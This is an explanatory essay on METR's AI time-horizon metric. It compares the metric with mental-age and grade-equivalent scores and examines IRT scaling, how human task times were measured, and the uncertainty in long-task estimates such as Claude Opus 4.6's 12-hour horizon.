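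The line may also have to bend eventually. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR mentions that an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual work that people can, would arguably have an infinite horizon. If such a system has finite ability, infinitely many doublings must fit into a finite range of ability, so later doublings must cover less and less of that range. Height equivalents follow the same pattern near the end of growth, when the last few centimetres cover all the remaining years. We can't tell from this argument where the bend would begin.

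### Why human time might grow exponentially

Gregory Lewis's suggestion that human times grow exponentially with difficulty would explain the straight line. His essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, puts it roughly as a formula:

human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − the person's ability)

An adult who knows the times tables answers a multiplication question faster than a child who has to work it out. That adult might need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a mathematics doctoral student could answer quickly. The times differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, but few people would say that mathematical ability differs by the same factors. If Lewis is right, the exponential growth of horizons reflects a fact about how long tasks take people.

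He cites research on how long people take over test items. The times for any one item approximately follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) lists four studies in which this distribution fitted better than other common ones. The psychometrician Wim van der Linden built a model on this regularity that *A New Fit Assessment Framework for Common Factor Models Using Generalized Residuals* (2024) counts among the most widely used for response times. *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018) gives its formula:

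log time = time intensity of the item − speed of the person + random error

With natural logarithms, a person whose speed is one unit lower takes about 2.7 times as long on every item. This supports part of Lewis's claim, that differences between people multiply the time needed. It doesn't show that time grows exponentially with difficulty, because an item's time intensity is just its typical log time and the model has no separate measure of difficulty to compare it with.

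The model also measures speed, which is different from ability, since someone can answer quickly by guessing and get most answers wrong. Lewis acknowledges that response-time models usually treat speed and accuracy separately, and he combines them because they are positively correlated. That correlation is enough to say that harder items tend to take longer, but not to establish an exponential relation, since many other curves would also produce a positive correlation.

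The AI results are better evidence on this point because Liu and colleagues, and Nguyen and Fithian, estimated difficulty from successes and failures and could compare it with time. But they measured difficulty for AI systems, and Lewis's explanation concerns difficulty for people. A direct test would estimate the difficulty of a set of long tasks from human success rates and check whether the time people take rises exponentially with difficulty.

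### Six points per doubling

Lewis also compared horizons with a simple score, the percentage of METR's tasks that a system completes. This score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling. METR's elaborate calculation therefore compares systems in nearly the same way as counting successes does.

IRT predicts this. When every system attempts the same tasks, a system's total number of successes contains nearly all the information in the data about its ability, and in the Rasch model it contains all of it. Ability in METR's formula is proportional to the log horizon, so the total has to track the log horizon closely.

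The number six comes mostly from how METR chose its tasks. The range from one second to 30 hours covers about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range, each doubling would contain about 6 per cent of them, and a system whose horizon doubled would gain about six points. If METR had written twice as many tasks between one and two hours, systems passing through that range would have gained points faster. Lewis finds a slight bend in the line near a score of 25 per cent, where the tasks change from very short software actions to HCAST tasks, and attributes it to the mix of tasks.

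We can't tell from the score whether hours or doublings better represent ability, because its nearly linear relation to the log horizon depends on tasks being spread evenly over doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over hours instead, almost none would be short, and scores would follow raw horizons more closely.

### The case for hours

Some people would deny that taking the logarithm of the horizon brings it closer to true ability. An hour is a real quantity, two hours are twice as long as one, and employers pay for labour by the hour. On this view, a system that can do two-hour tasks is worth about twice as much as one that can do one-hour tasks, and AI ability really is growing exponentially.

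Lewis takes the possibility seriously, noting that human eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness, and that our impressions of ability might compress large differences in the same way. But anyone who measures AI ability in hours should measure human ability that way too. On that scale, a child who goes from the times tables to a doctorate in mathematics has improved by many orders of magnitude, and a system could be a hundred times better than the average expert and still be far from the best human performance. One version update of Claude would also be a bigger advance than everything before it, which Lewis finds absurd. These consequences are odd but not contradictory, and someone who cares mainly about how much labour AI can replace might accept them.

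Hours have a firmer justification as a scale if AI systems fail at a steady rate. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Halving the failure rate would double the horizon, so a doubling in hours would mean that the system gets through twice as much human work per failure.

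Ord later withdrew the proposal because success falls more slowly on long tasks than it would at a constant failure rate. Zhao proves that the fitted curves don't rule out a constant rate within each task. Tasks with different failure rates can together produce METR's curve, even if each task's rate is constant. This works whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and at METR's average slope it is about a fifth. But failure rates that rise during a task can produce exactly the same curve, so METR's curve doesn't establish the constant rate that the argument for hours depends on.

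### Whether IRT gives real intervals

The argument for doublings shows only that each doubling takes an equal step of Rasch ability, and critics of IRT doubt that these steps are equal in anything except log-odds.

Supporters of the Rasch model start from a requirement called specific objectivity: a comparison between two people must not depend on which items they took. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which develops a test for university students, explains that this requirement leads to the Rasch formula. The test's designers choose items to fit the formula, rather than choosing a formula to fit the items as in other branches of IRT. They argue that if the fit is good, both people and items have positions on an interval scale that stays the same across populations.

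The psychometrician Frederic Lord disagreed that the formula deserves this status. According to Schulz and Nicewander, he showed in 1980 that one can stretch the ability scale and rewrite the success curve to match. The new curve is also simple and fits the data exactly as well, but growth looks quite different on the new scale.

METR's formula can serve as an example of Lord's point. Zhao writes it with the horizon in ordinary units of time:

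chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b is METR's slope divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.87 when the slope is 0.6. For a two-hour horizon and a one-hour task, this gives a 65% chance of success, the same as the log-odds version. The two versions agree for every other system and task, so no pattern of successes and failures could favour one over the other. In both, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on every task by 1.82. Ability rises by 0.6 units if it is measured in log-odds and doubles if it is measured in hours.

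Ability can also be measured on other scales. Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024), in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, convert the ability scale of any fitted IRT model to a ratio scale whose unit is the bit, the standard unit of information. They recommend it for comparing models whose ability scales have different shapes. The conversion doesn't change how well the model fits the data, so that fit can't show that either the original units or bits are the right ones.

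Data can sometimes rule out a particular success curve. Chess federations replaced the bell-curve formula in their ratings with a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the old formula predicted. AI benchmark data are less informative. Lewis cites a test on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which a logistic curve and a straight line with cut-offs at the ends fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). He expects the choice of curve to change small gaps between systems but leave the broad picture much the same. If he is right, comparisons between distant systems are more reliable than claims that one release was a slightly bigger step than the last.

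Lewis also relays an objection from the psychologist Joel Michell. If each test item were so precise that everyone above a certain ability passed it and everyone below failed, the results would rank people perfectly but wouldn't measure the distances between them, because passing ten items instead of nine doesn't show how far apart the ninth and tenth items are. Psychologists call this a Guttman scale. *TopicResponse* (2016), which uses the Rasch model to measure learning in online courses, describes the model as the probabilistic counterpart of a Guttman scale and says that its error model produces the interval scale. Michell finds it suspicious that the units depend on error, since more precise items should improve a measurement and here they remove its units.

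Lewis answers that very sharp items may not be better. They show only whether someone is above or below a threshold, while an item that people pass with varying probability also shows how far above or below they are. This answer holds only if the variation comes from ability. If it comes from distraction or careless marking, the Rasch units partly measure noise.

Time horizons are less exposed to Michell's objection than other IRT scores, because their spacing doesn't depend on chance. Suppose every AI system had a sharp threshold, passing all tasks below it and failing all tasks above it. METR could still read a system's horizon from the human times of the tasks on either side of its threshold. But even if the tenth task took people twice as long as the ninth, METR wouldn't know whether the increase in difficulty from the ninth to the tenth was the same as from the eighth to the ninth. Nguyen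 and Fithian's method couldn't determine this either if the thresholds were perfectly sharp.

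## Which people set the standard, and what "equivalent" means

Even if an age scale had equal units, people could misunderstand what its scores are equivalent to. A nine-year-old with a mental age of twelve doesn't necessarily think like a twelve-year-old. She may have reached the same total score through quick reasoning and a good memory, while the twelve-year-old relied more on vocabulary and three extra years of school.

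Grade equivalents can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose a fourth-grader gets a grade equivalent of 7.5 on a fourth-grade mathematics test. The score means that she did as well on fourth-grade material as a pupil halfway through seventh grade would be expected to do. Her parents may conclude that she is ready for seventh-grade mathematics, but the test contains none. Even the comparison with seventh-graders may be a guess, since publishers usually try a fourth-grade test only on pupils in nearby grades and extrapolate to the others.

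### The mental age of army recruits

An equivalent also depends on who is in the reference group. People in the United States argued publicly about this in 1922. During the First World War, psychologists under Robert Yerkes had tested about 1.7 million army recruits with two new group tests, Alpha for men who read English well and Beta for the rest. They converted a sample of the results to mental ages on the Stanford-Binet scale. In their 1921 report, the average white recruit had a mental age of about 13, while Terman's norm for adults was 16.

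In *The Revolt Against Civilization*, the writer Lothrop Stoddard wrote that the average American had a mental age of only about fourteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann replied in *The New Republic* that this was as silly as saying that the average mile is three quarters of a mile long. The average adult cannot score below the adult average. If tests of more than a million men disagreed with the adult norm, the norm was more likely to be wrong, because Terman had based it on a few dozen businessmen and older high-school pupils at a time when most Americans never finished high school.

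The recruits were an imperfect norm too, since schooling helped on the tests and many recruits had little of it. But the average recruit's answers were the same whether he was compared with Terman's group, which put him three years behind, or with the other recruits, which made him average.

### The people behind human time

METR's human times also come from a small and unusual group. Kwa and colleagues report that most of the professionals METR pays went to one of the world's top 100 universities, and that they average about five years of relevant experience. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times.

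The people METR timed are probably better than the average software engineer, which shortens the human times, though the best engineers at AI companies would be faster. They also start each task without knowing the project, which lengthens the times. METR thinks the second effect is probably larger, and that its figures therefore overstate how long experts would need for equivalent work in their own jobs.

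The people and the way they were timed both vary across the suite. METR employees did the tasks that take less than a minute, in a web application that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer. Contractors did the HCAST tasks, and their times include reading the instructions. For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time at eight hours and measured how good a result people could reach. One of Nguyen and Fithian's conditions for a valid horizon is that human time should have the same objective meaning on every task, which they assume without testing.

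Reading time matters most on short tasks. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25 and 75 per cent of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If two tasks each need five minutes of reading, and the first then needs one minute of work and the second needs five minutes, their human times are six and ten minutes. The second task therefore looks less than twice as long, even though it involves five times as much work.

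METR also calculates a task's human time using only the people who succeed. An age norm includes everyone in the age group, so children who fail an item lower the typical score. On many of METR's longer tasks, fewer than half of the people who try succeed. Suppose one person finishes a task in one hour, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after six. METR's human time would be two hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If the third person would have needed at least six hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least about 2.9 hours.

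Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because some had causes that don't make a task harder for an AI system. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or quit early, since they could expect to earn more on another task. But some failures surely happened because the task was hard, for example because it required a lucky guess, and Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving these out may make their times for long tasks too short.

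Estimates replace missing timings for 29 per cent of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, up from 12 per cent in the 2025 paper. These estimates can be wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data put the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

### Contractors and people who know the code

To test how much familiarity with the code matters, METR had contractors attempt issues from one of its own repositories that its staff had already fixed. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Fixing an error that occurred when a program saved a plot took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another issue took a staff member 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

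Only four issues have times for both groups, and staff working on their own code have about as large an advantage as anyone could. Still, if the ratio held generally, a system with a 90-minute horizon based on contractor times would have a horizon of 5 to 18 minutes based on staff times. Both figures would be correct, but an employer who wanted to replace the staff would need the one based on staff times.

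Kwa and colleagues also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues. The models' success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than the staff's times predicted. The simplest issue for the staff, writing comments in ten Python files, took them less than five minutes. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and the models never fully succeeded in about 30 runs.

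The models therefore resembled the contractors in how much they could do, but they struggled with different things. Contractors often had to look up the tools and techniques that the repository used, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. Similarly, the nine-year-old with a mental age of twelve has the same total score as an older child but different strengths.

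### The contractors' own time horizon

The horizon formula also works on people, so METR applied it to the contractors. METR expected a horizon of around eight hours, because it paid them for up to eight hours on a task, but the result was about 1.5 hours. GPT-5's horizon is longer, at 2 hours and 17 minutes, which seems to imply that GPT-5 was already a better engineer than the professionals in August 2025.

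The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because a person's horizon depends heavily on how long they keep trying. A contractor who quits a four-hour task after an hour to earn more elsewhere lowers the human horizon. A security specialist also lowers it when she fails a machine learning task that no employer would have assigned to her. With a different contract, the same people could have a horizon several times as long without being any better at programming. The tasks would still be unfamiliar and self-contained, so they would leave out much of what makes an engineer valuable to a project she already knows.

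*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defends comparing AI systems with the contractors' actual success rates. People, like AI systems, succeed less often as tasks get longer, so requiring a 50% success rate from AI on eight-hour tasks may demand more than the contractors achieved. Using the contractors' rates, the essay estimates that AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. An advantage of this comparison is that people and AI systems attempt the same tasks. However, people are most tempted to quit on long tasks, which matter most for the comparison, so the contractors' rates could be far below what motivated people would achieve. A convincing test would have to pay people well enough to persist.

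### How errors in human time affect horizons

METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent by counting failed attempts. It also accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals by 14 per cent. The widening is small because errors that differ randomly from task to task mostly cancel out.

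Contractors' times for the same task differ a good deal. If every human time were wrong in the same direction by about the size of this spread, the errors wouldn't cancel, and horizons would be 2.3 times longer or shorter. A 12-hour horizon could then really be 5 hours or 28. The choice of average also matters. METR estimates in its January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons that replacing the geometric mean with the ordinary average would raise the human times by about 25 per cent.

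Doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in ErnestScribbler's variations. Errors that grow with task length are a greater risk to them, but the METR note argues that even these would matter little, because the human times span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks and four times too short for the longest, the true range would be 15 doublings, and the 2025 paper's doubling time of 207 days would fall to about 180.

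The same kind of error matters more over a shorter range of task lengths. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for data. If METR did, it could count three doublings between one hour and eight, when it would have counted four with equally skilled people. If the best systems took a year to cover that range, METR would report a doubling time of four months instead of three, understating the speed of progress.

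Guessed times, which are most common for long tasks, could cause a similar error. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the METR note's author, pointed out that if the guesses are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR has already seen a large effect of this kind on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from public code repositories. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had its own contractors attempt six of the tasks:

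| Annotators' category | Typical time by their estimate | Contractors' average time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

The contractors took more than eight times as long as the annotators estimated on the easy tasks, but only about 10 per cent longer on the hard ones. Knowing the code saves the largest share of the time when the fix itself is quick. A system that progresses from the easy tasks to the hard ones therefore gains almost five doublings of its time horizon by the annotators' estimates, but two by the contractors' times.

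Kwa and colleagues think this helps explain why they measured a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. Six tasks are too few for a precise correction, but the case shows that changing the reference group can change the growth rate of time horizons as well as their level, if the change affects some task lengths more than others.

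### Whether tasks of equal length are equally hard for AI

Two-hour tasks can differ widely in difficulty for the same AI system, so the word "equivalent" is not entirely safe. Of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third and always failed another third. Human time is still a good guide across METR's whole suite, where its logarithm accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in how often AI systems succeed at a task.

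Some of the remaining variation comes from what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work harder, such as limited resources, mistakes that can't be undone, and real-time coordination. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. METR's tasks had 3.2 of the features on average and never more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

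Success rates followed much the same trend on messy and tidy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, they rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups on tasks shorter than an hour. Messiness therefore seems to lower horizons without slowing their growth, at least up to the moderate levels in METR's suite.

The differences between kinds of work are much bigger. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and found that the best systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and scientific questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks using websites and desktop programs, so a system that could handle 100-minute programming tasks could manage only one or two minutes of such work. The developers of OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75 per cent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse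 clicks, which rarely trouble people.

The METR note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. An AI system therefore has different horizons for different kinds of task, much as a child can have a mental age of twelve in vocabulary and eight in arithmetic. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its benchmarks hardly cover the skills required for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

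Differences between domains also depend on which people METR compares the systems with. For questions in the style of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, METR estimated the time needed by someone who gets about 10 of the 15 right, roughly the level of the country's top 250 contestants. The very best contestants would need less time, so using them as the standard would shorten the AI horizons. For another mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself. Mathematics and software horizons therefore came out at similar lengths partly because of whom METR chose.

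METR found exponential growth or faster in every domain it could measure, and cites this as evidence that its software results are not a fluke. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the benchmark and the forecasts people base on it, led to a dispute over this evidence. In a reply to readers, the critic objected that the other benchmarks share METR's weaknesses: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. These shared weaknesses make agreement between the benchmarks weaker support than nine independent measurements would be, though they wouldn't by themselves make every trend exponential.

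### When human time is a poor guide

A horizon means little if longer tasks aren't harder for AI. Video benchmarks illustrate the problem, although METR had only the lengths of the videos and no timings of people. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, which would be an odd way to describe a system that gets about a third of the questions wrong on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

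Long videos contain a lot of irrelevant material, so METR also tried counting only the segments needed to answer each question. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions labelled this way. Each doubling of the relevant length lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR suspects that a question about a long video usually requires no more steps than one about a short video. People who can skip through a long video may not need much more time either, so their actual times might predict success better than video length does.

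The price of a job is another possible substitute for human time. Price had no significant relation to o1's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, even though it should reflect the hours of work fairly well there. The reason is unclear, according to the METR note.

Mertens and colleagues (2026) tested a broad range of tasks from the labour market and, according to Nguyen and Fithian, found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success. This is a more direct challenge than the video results because it concerns human time itself and the kind of work that people most want to know about. Nguyen and Fithian add that a single scale of difficulty might still work for such tasks if it doesn't depend on human time.

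The formula shows what happens to a horizon when the link is weak. Take two systems that both have a two-hour horizon, one on tasks where the slope is 0.6, as in METR's suite, and one on tasks where it is 0.2:

| Human time | Chance of success, slope 0.6 | Chance of success, slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 35% |

In the second case, the horizon hardly separates the tasks that the system can do from those it can't. A small improvement in the system also changes it a lot. If both systems improve enough to succeed on 55 per cent of two-hour tasks, the first horizon rises by about a quarter and the second doubles. It is therefore sensible for METR to leave out benchmarks with very shallow slopes, but this means the published horizons come from the domains where human time best predicts a system's success.

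### What a horizon means for delegating work

METR agrees with much of this criticism. It recognises in its note that the choice of tasks may favour or disfavour AI, since evaluators mostly write tasks that current systems can't do but might manage in a year or two. Automatic scoring also favours AI, because developers can train models on any task that a program can mark. Newsroom America mentions this kind of training as a source of the gains in coding and mathematics. AI performance dropped substantially when METR had people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

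The note still defends the horizon as an intuitive, imprecise comparison with people, but it rejects the inference that a manager can hand a system every task shorter than its horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, especially if mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because a system that needs help half as often will probably get stuck in more complicated ways, which will take a person longer to fix each time.

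## What happens with very long and very short tasks

Average performance on tests like Binet's levels off in the middle teens, so an adult who does clearly better than her peers has no true mental age.

### Mental ages above the adult plateau

Terman wanted to score able adults anyway. His 1916 Stanford-Binet had six "average adult" items above the fourteen-year level, and six "superior adult" items above those. The credit for each item, two months up to the ten-year level, also went up:

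| Level | Items | Months per item | Mental age after passing everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 8 | 3 | 12 years 0 months |
| 14 years | 6 | 4 | 14 years 0 months |
| Average adult | 6 | 5 | 16 years 6 months |
| Superior adult | 6 | 6 | 19 years 6 months |

The test had no eleven-year or thirteen-year level, so the items at 12 and at 14 each had to cover two years. The credit for the superior adult items could not be based on any age group. Terman divided adults' mental ages by 16, so an adult who passed every item had a ratio IQ of 122. A child could score much higher, since an eight-year-old with a mental age of 12 had an IQ of 150.

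In 1937 Terman and Maud Merrill published a revision with three superior adult levels. The highest mental age rose to 22 years 10 months, which they divided by 15 to give an IQ of 152. They set the credits so that adults' IQs would vary about as much as children's, and accepted that mental ages above 15 were artificial. The typical 22-year-old has a mental age of about 15, so someone with a mental age of 22 years 10 months scores well above the typical 22-year-old.

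The invented ages still ranked adults, but they were no longer age equivalents. Children's results determined how many months an item was worth at the lower levels, but at the top, Terman and Merrill chose the quotients they wanted and calculated the months that would produce them.

### How one more correct answer adds months

Larger credits also increase the effect of luck. On the 1916 test, a lucky guess added two months to a mental age at the ten-year level and six months at the superior adult level.

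Tests scored by the number of correct answers have the same problem. If tiredness and guessing can shift a picture vocabulary score by four answers either way, the age equivalent could be off by about three months at age four and by a year and a half at age seventeen. Pearson warns that a six-month delay in an older pupil may reflect a difference of one or two answers, and says many tests stop reporting age equivalents above a certain age because high ones are unreliable.

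Age equivalents can be just as unstable at the bottom of a test. On a test for schoolchildren, the typical three-year-old might get one item right and the typical four-year-old two. A typical three-year-old who guessed one extra item correctly would then see their age equivalent rise by a whole year.

In each case, a small change in the score covers many months because the typical score barely changes with age.

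METR's very short tasks take care of the bottom of its own scale, but the top has been harder to extend.

### Claude Opus 4.6 near the end of the suite

Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon is 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes over 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is more than twice as long as any task. The interval is also lopsided, because the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is less than 2.3 times the lower end.

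The confidence interval extends further up than down because of how the bootstrap resamples tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Some random samples leave out most of the tasks it failed, so the fitted curve can stay above 50% well past 30 hours. Other samples include the failures two or three times, which lowers the horizon, but not by nearly as much, because the suite has plenty of tasks of an hour or two that Opus 4.6 usually solved.

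A few tasks can change a system's estimated time horizon by hours. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated horizons without the 34 tasks that METR had made public. Most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the fall came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86 per cent. This could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and simple checks by METR found no memorised answers. Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks that involve optimising a program. Barry concluded that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

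The labels on the long tasks are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true human time, and 80 per cent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the range, because the longest times in any set of noisy measurements are more likely to be too long than too short. The pupil with the best mark in the class usually does a little worse on the next test for the same reason. When a system solves a 12-hour task that METR has labelled as 24 hours, its horizon rises too much.

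Nobody can remove the noise in the human times, so Barry added random errors of increasing size to them, measured how fast Opus 4.6's horizon rose, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. The estimate was 7 hours 38 minutes. He warned against relying on it, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

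He also tried capping every human time at eight hours, which lowered recent systems' horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, and so were longer than any task in the altered data. A fitted curve can give a horizon longer than the longest task, just as Terman and Merrill's credits could give an age above the oldest age group.

Most of Barry's adjustments lower the horizons of the strongest systems. However, he did not account for people who failed to finish tasks, and ErnestScribbler's correction for those failures raises horizons by a similar amount, so it's not clear that the 12-hour estimate is too high. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its list of horizons, it published a warning about measurements above 16 hours. That warning doesn't apply to the 12-hour estimate.

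Extrapolation can produce much stranger numbers. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a horizon as the task length at which an AI system and METR's contractors are equally likely to succeed. For Claude Opus 4.5, this is 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Assuming that properly motivated people would do about twice as well as the contractors on the longest tasks, the horizon drops to 35.9 minutes. The horizon is the point where the two success curves cross, and because the curves run almost side by side, tiny differences between them can move that point a long way. The essay concludes that Claude had roughly caught up with the contractors and that METR needs better human data.

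### What it costs to time longer tasks

The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 raise the ceiling only if the times listed for humans to complete them are right. Newsroom America describes these tasks as *estimated* to take people far longer than the original ones. In the previous suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and probably cost more than a million dollars. METR might have to pay for twice as many attempts to get two usable times per task, because only about half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded.

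Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the cost. If a working year is 2,000 hours, two attempts at each of 50 year-long tasks would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred years of work for one person. At the same rate of pay, that would cost over 60 million dollars. The results would also take at least a year to arrive, and by then the best systems might do the tasks easily.

Suites of longer tasks will therefore have to rely mostly on estimates. Barry could check the accuracy of METR's guesses only on tasks that somebody later finished. For tasks too long to time, the error could be larger than a factor of four, and there would be no timings to check the estimates against.

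### Tasks that no person has finished

If nobody finishes a task, METR has no successful times to average, so a researcher estimates how long a person would need. This is reasonable when the task resembles others that people have done. For example, a programmer can give a fair guess at how long an unfinished piece of software would take.

Some tasks that AI systems now complete don't resemble anything people have finished. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians proved special cases over the following decades. OpenAI's models proved the full conjecture in October 2026, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

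The 35 years that the conjecture was open are not its human time, because many people worked on it at once, most of them alongside other problems, and none finished. Their failures do suggest a rough lower bound. Suppose mathematicians had spent a hundred person-years on it, each with the same chance of producing a proof. If that chance had been 3 per cent, the probability of a hundred failures would have been below 5 per cent. The chance was therefore probably lower, which makes the expected time at least 33 person-years. The same failures are also consistent with 50 person-years, 5,000 person-years, or a problem that people would never have solved.

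Nobody can settle the matter by timing people now, because the proof is public. The result also doesn't show that OpenAI's models have a time horizon of decades. A horizon depends on failures as well as successes, so evaluators would need to choose a set of comparably hard problems in advance and count the ones the models failed to solve.

A human time for the conjecture would be like a mental age of 22. No one can measure either number in the usual way, because no age group reaches that score and no person finished the proof. Someone has to make up the value, but because it is in a familiar unit, readers may think it came from the usual comparison with people.

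The obstacles differ, though. Testing more people would never reveal an age at which the average person has a mental age of 22, because people stop improving long before that age. Human time has no biological maximum. A mathematician might have proved the conjecture in 2030, which would have given it a long but ordinary human time. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that even a superintelligence could have a finite horizon, perhaps of thousands or billions of years.

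No one's career lasts a thousand years, so a label of that length has to refer to many people working in turn or together. This changes what the label measures, because METR's horizon is meant to represent work in which each step must wait for the previous one.

### Whether very long tasks keep getting harder

Cotra doubts that many tasks are long in this sense. Debugging one failing test takes an hour, and several people can't usefully share the work. A browser game that takes a day is somewhat easier to divide, but its parts keep affecting each other. A month's work on an online shop divides fairly well, since one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory system. Work that takes several person-years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. Her tentative example of a real year-long task is a mathematician working on a hard conjecture.

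If long projects are only collections of shorter tasks, then beyond some length, tasks stop getting harder as the time humans need for them increases. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could then take on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. A tiny gain in ability would therefore raise its time horizon from 80 hours to infinity.

As performance levels off in adulthood, small differences in score correspond to larger and larger differences in age, until age equivalents stop working. The closest counterpart for time horizons would be task difficulty that stopped rising with the time humans need. Horizons would then fail in the same way, even if evaluators had perfect timings for every task. Nguyen and Fithian draw a hypothetical curve of this kind for tasks longer than a day, flat in some places and steep in others.

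Cotra expects division to work for many software projects, but probably not for everything. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed labeling tasks instead by the calendar time a large team would need, though teams are even more expensive to time than individuals. A year of easily divided work might then count as a few weeks, while a problem that more people can't speed up would keep its full length.

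### Why failing short tasks can lengthen a horizon

A test-taker who gets more answers right should not get a lower score, but this can happen with time horizons. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

The slope of the fitted curve is responsible. The original 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.41, and the altered ones a slope of about 0.65. These slopes give the following chances of success:

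| Human time | Actual results (slope 0.41, horizon 12 hours) | Short tasks all passed (slope 0.65, horizon 9 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

A steep curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but AI systems do occasionally fail them. For each result, logistic regression penalises a curve by minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave that result, so unlikely results add large penalties. A failure on a one-minute task adds 3.9 under the shallow curve and 5.9 under the steep one. A few such failures are enough to make the shallow curve fit better overall.

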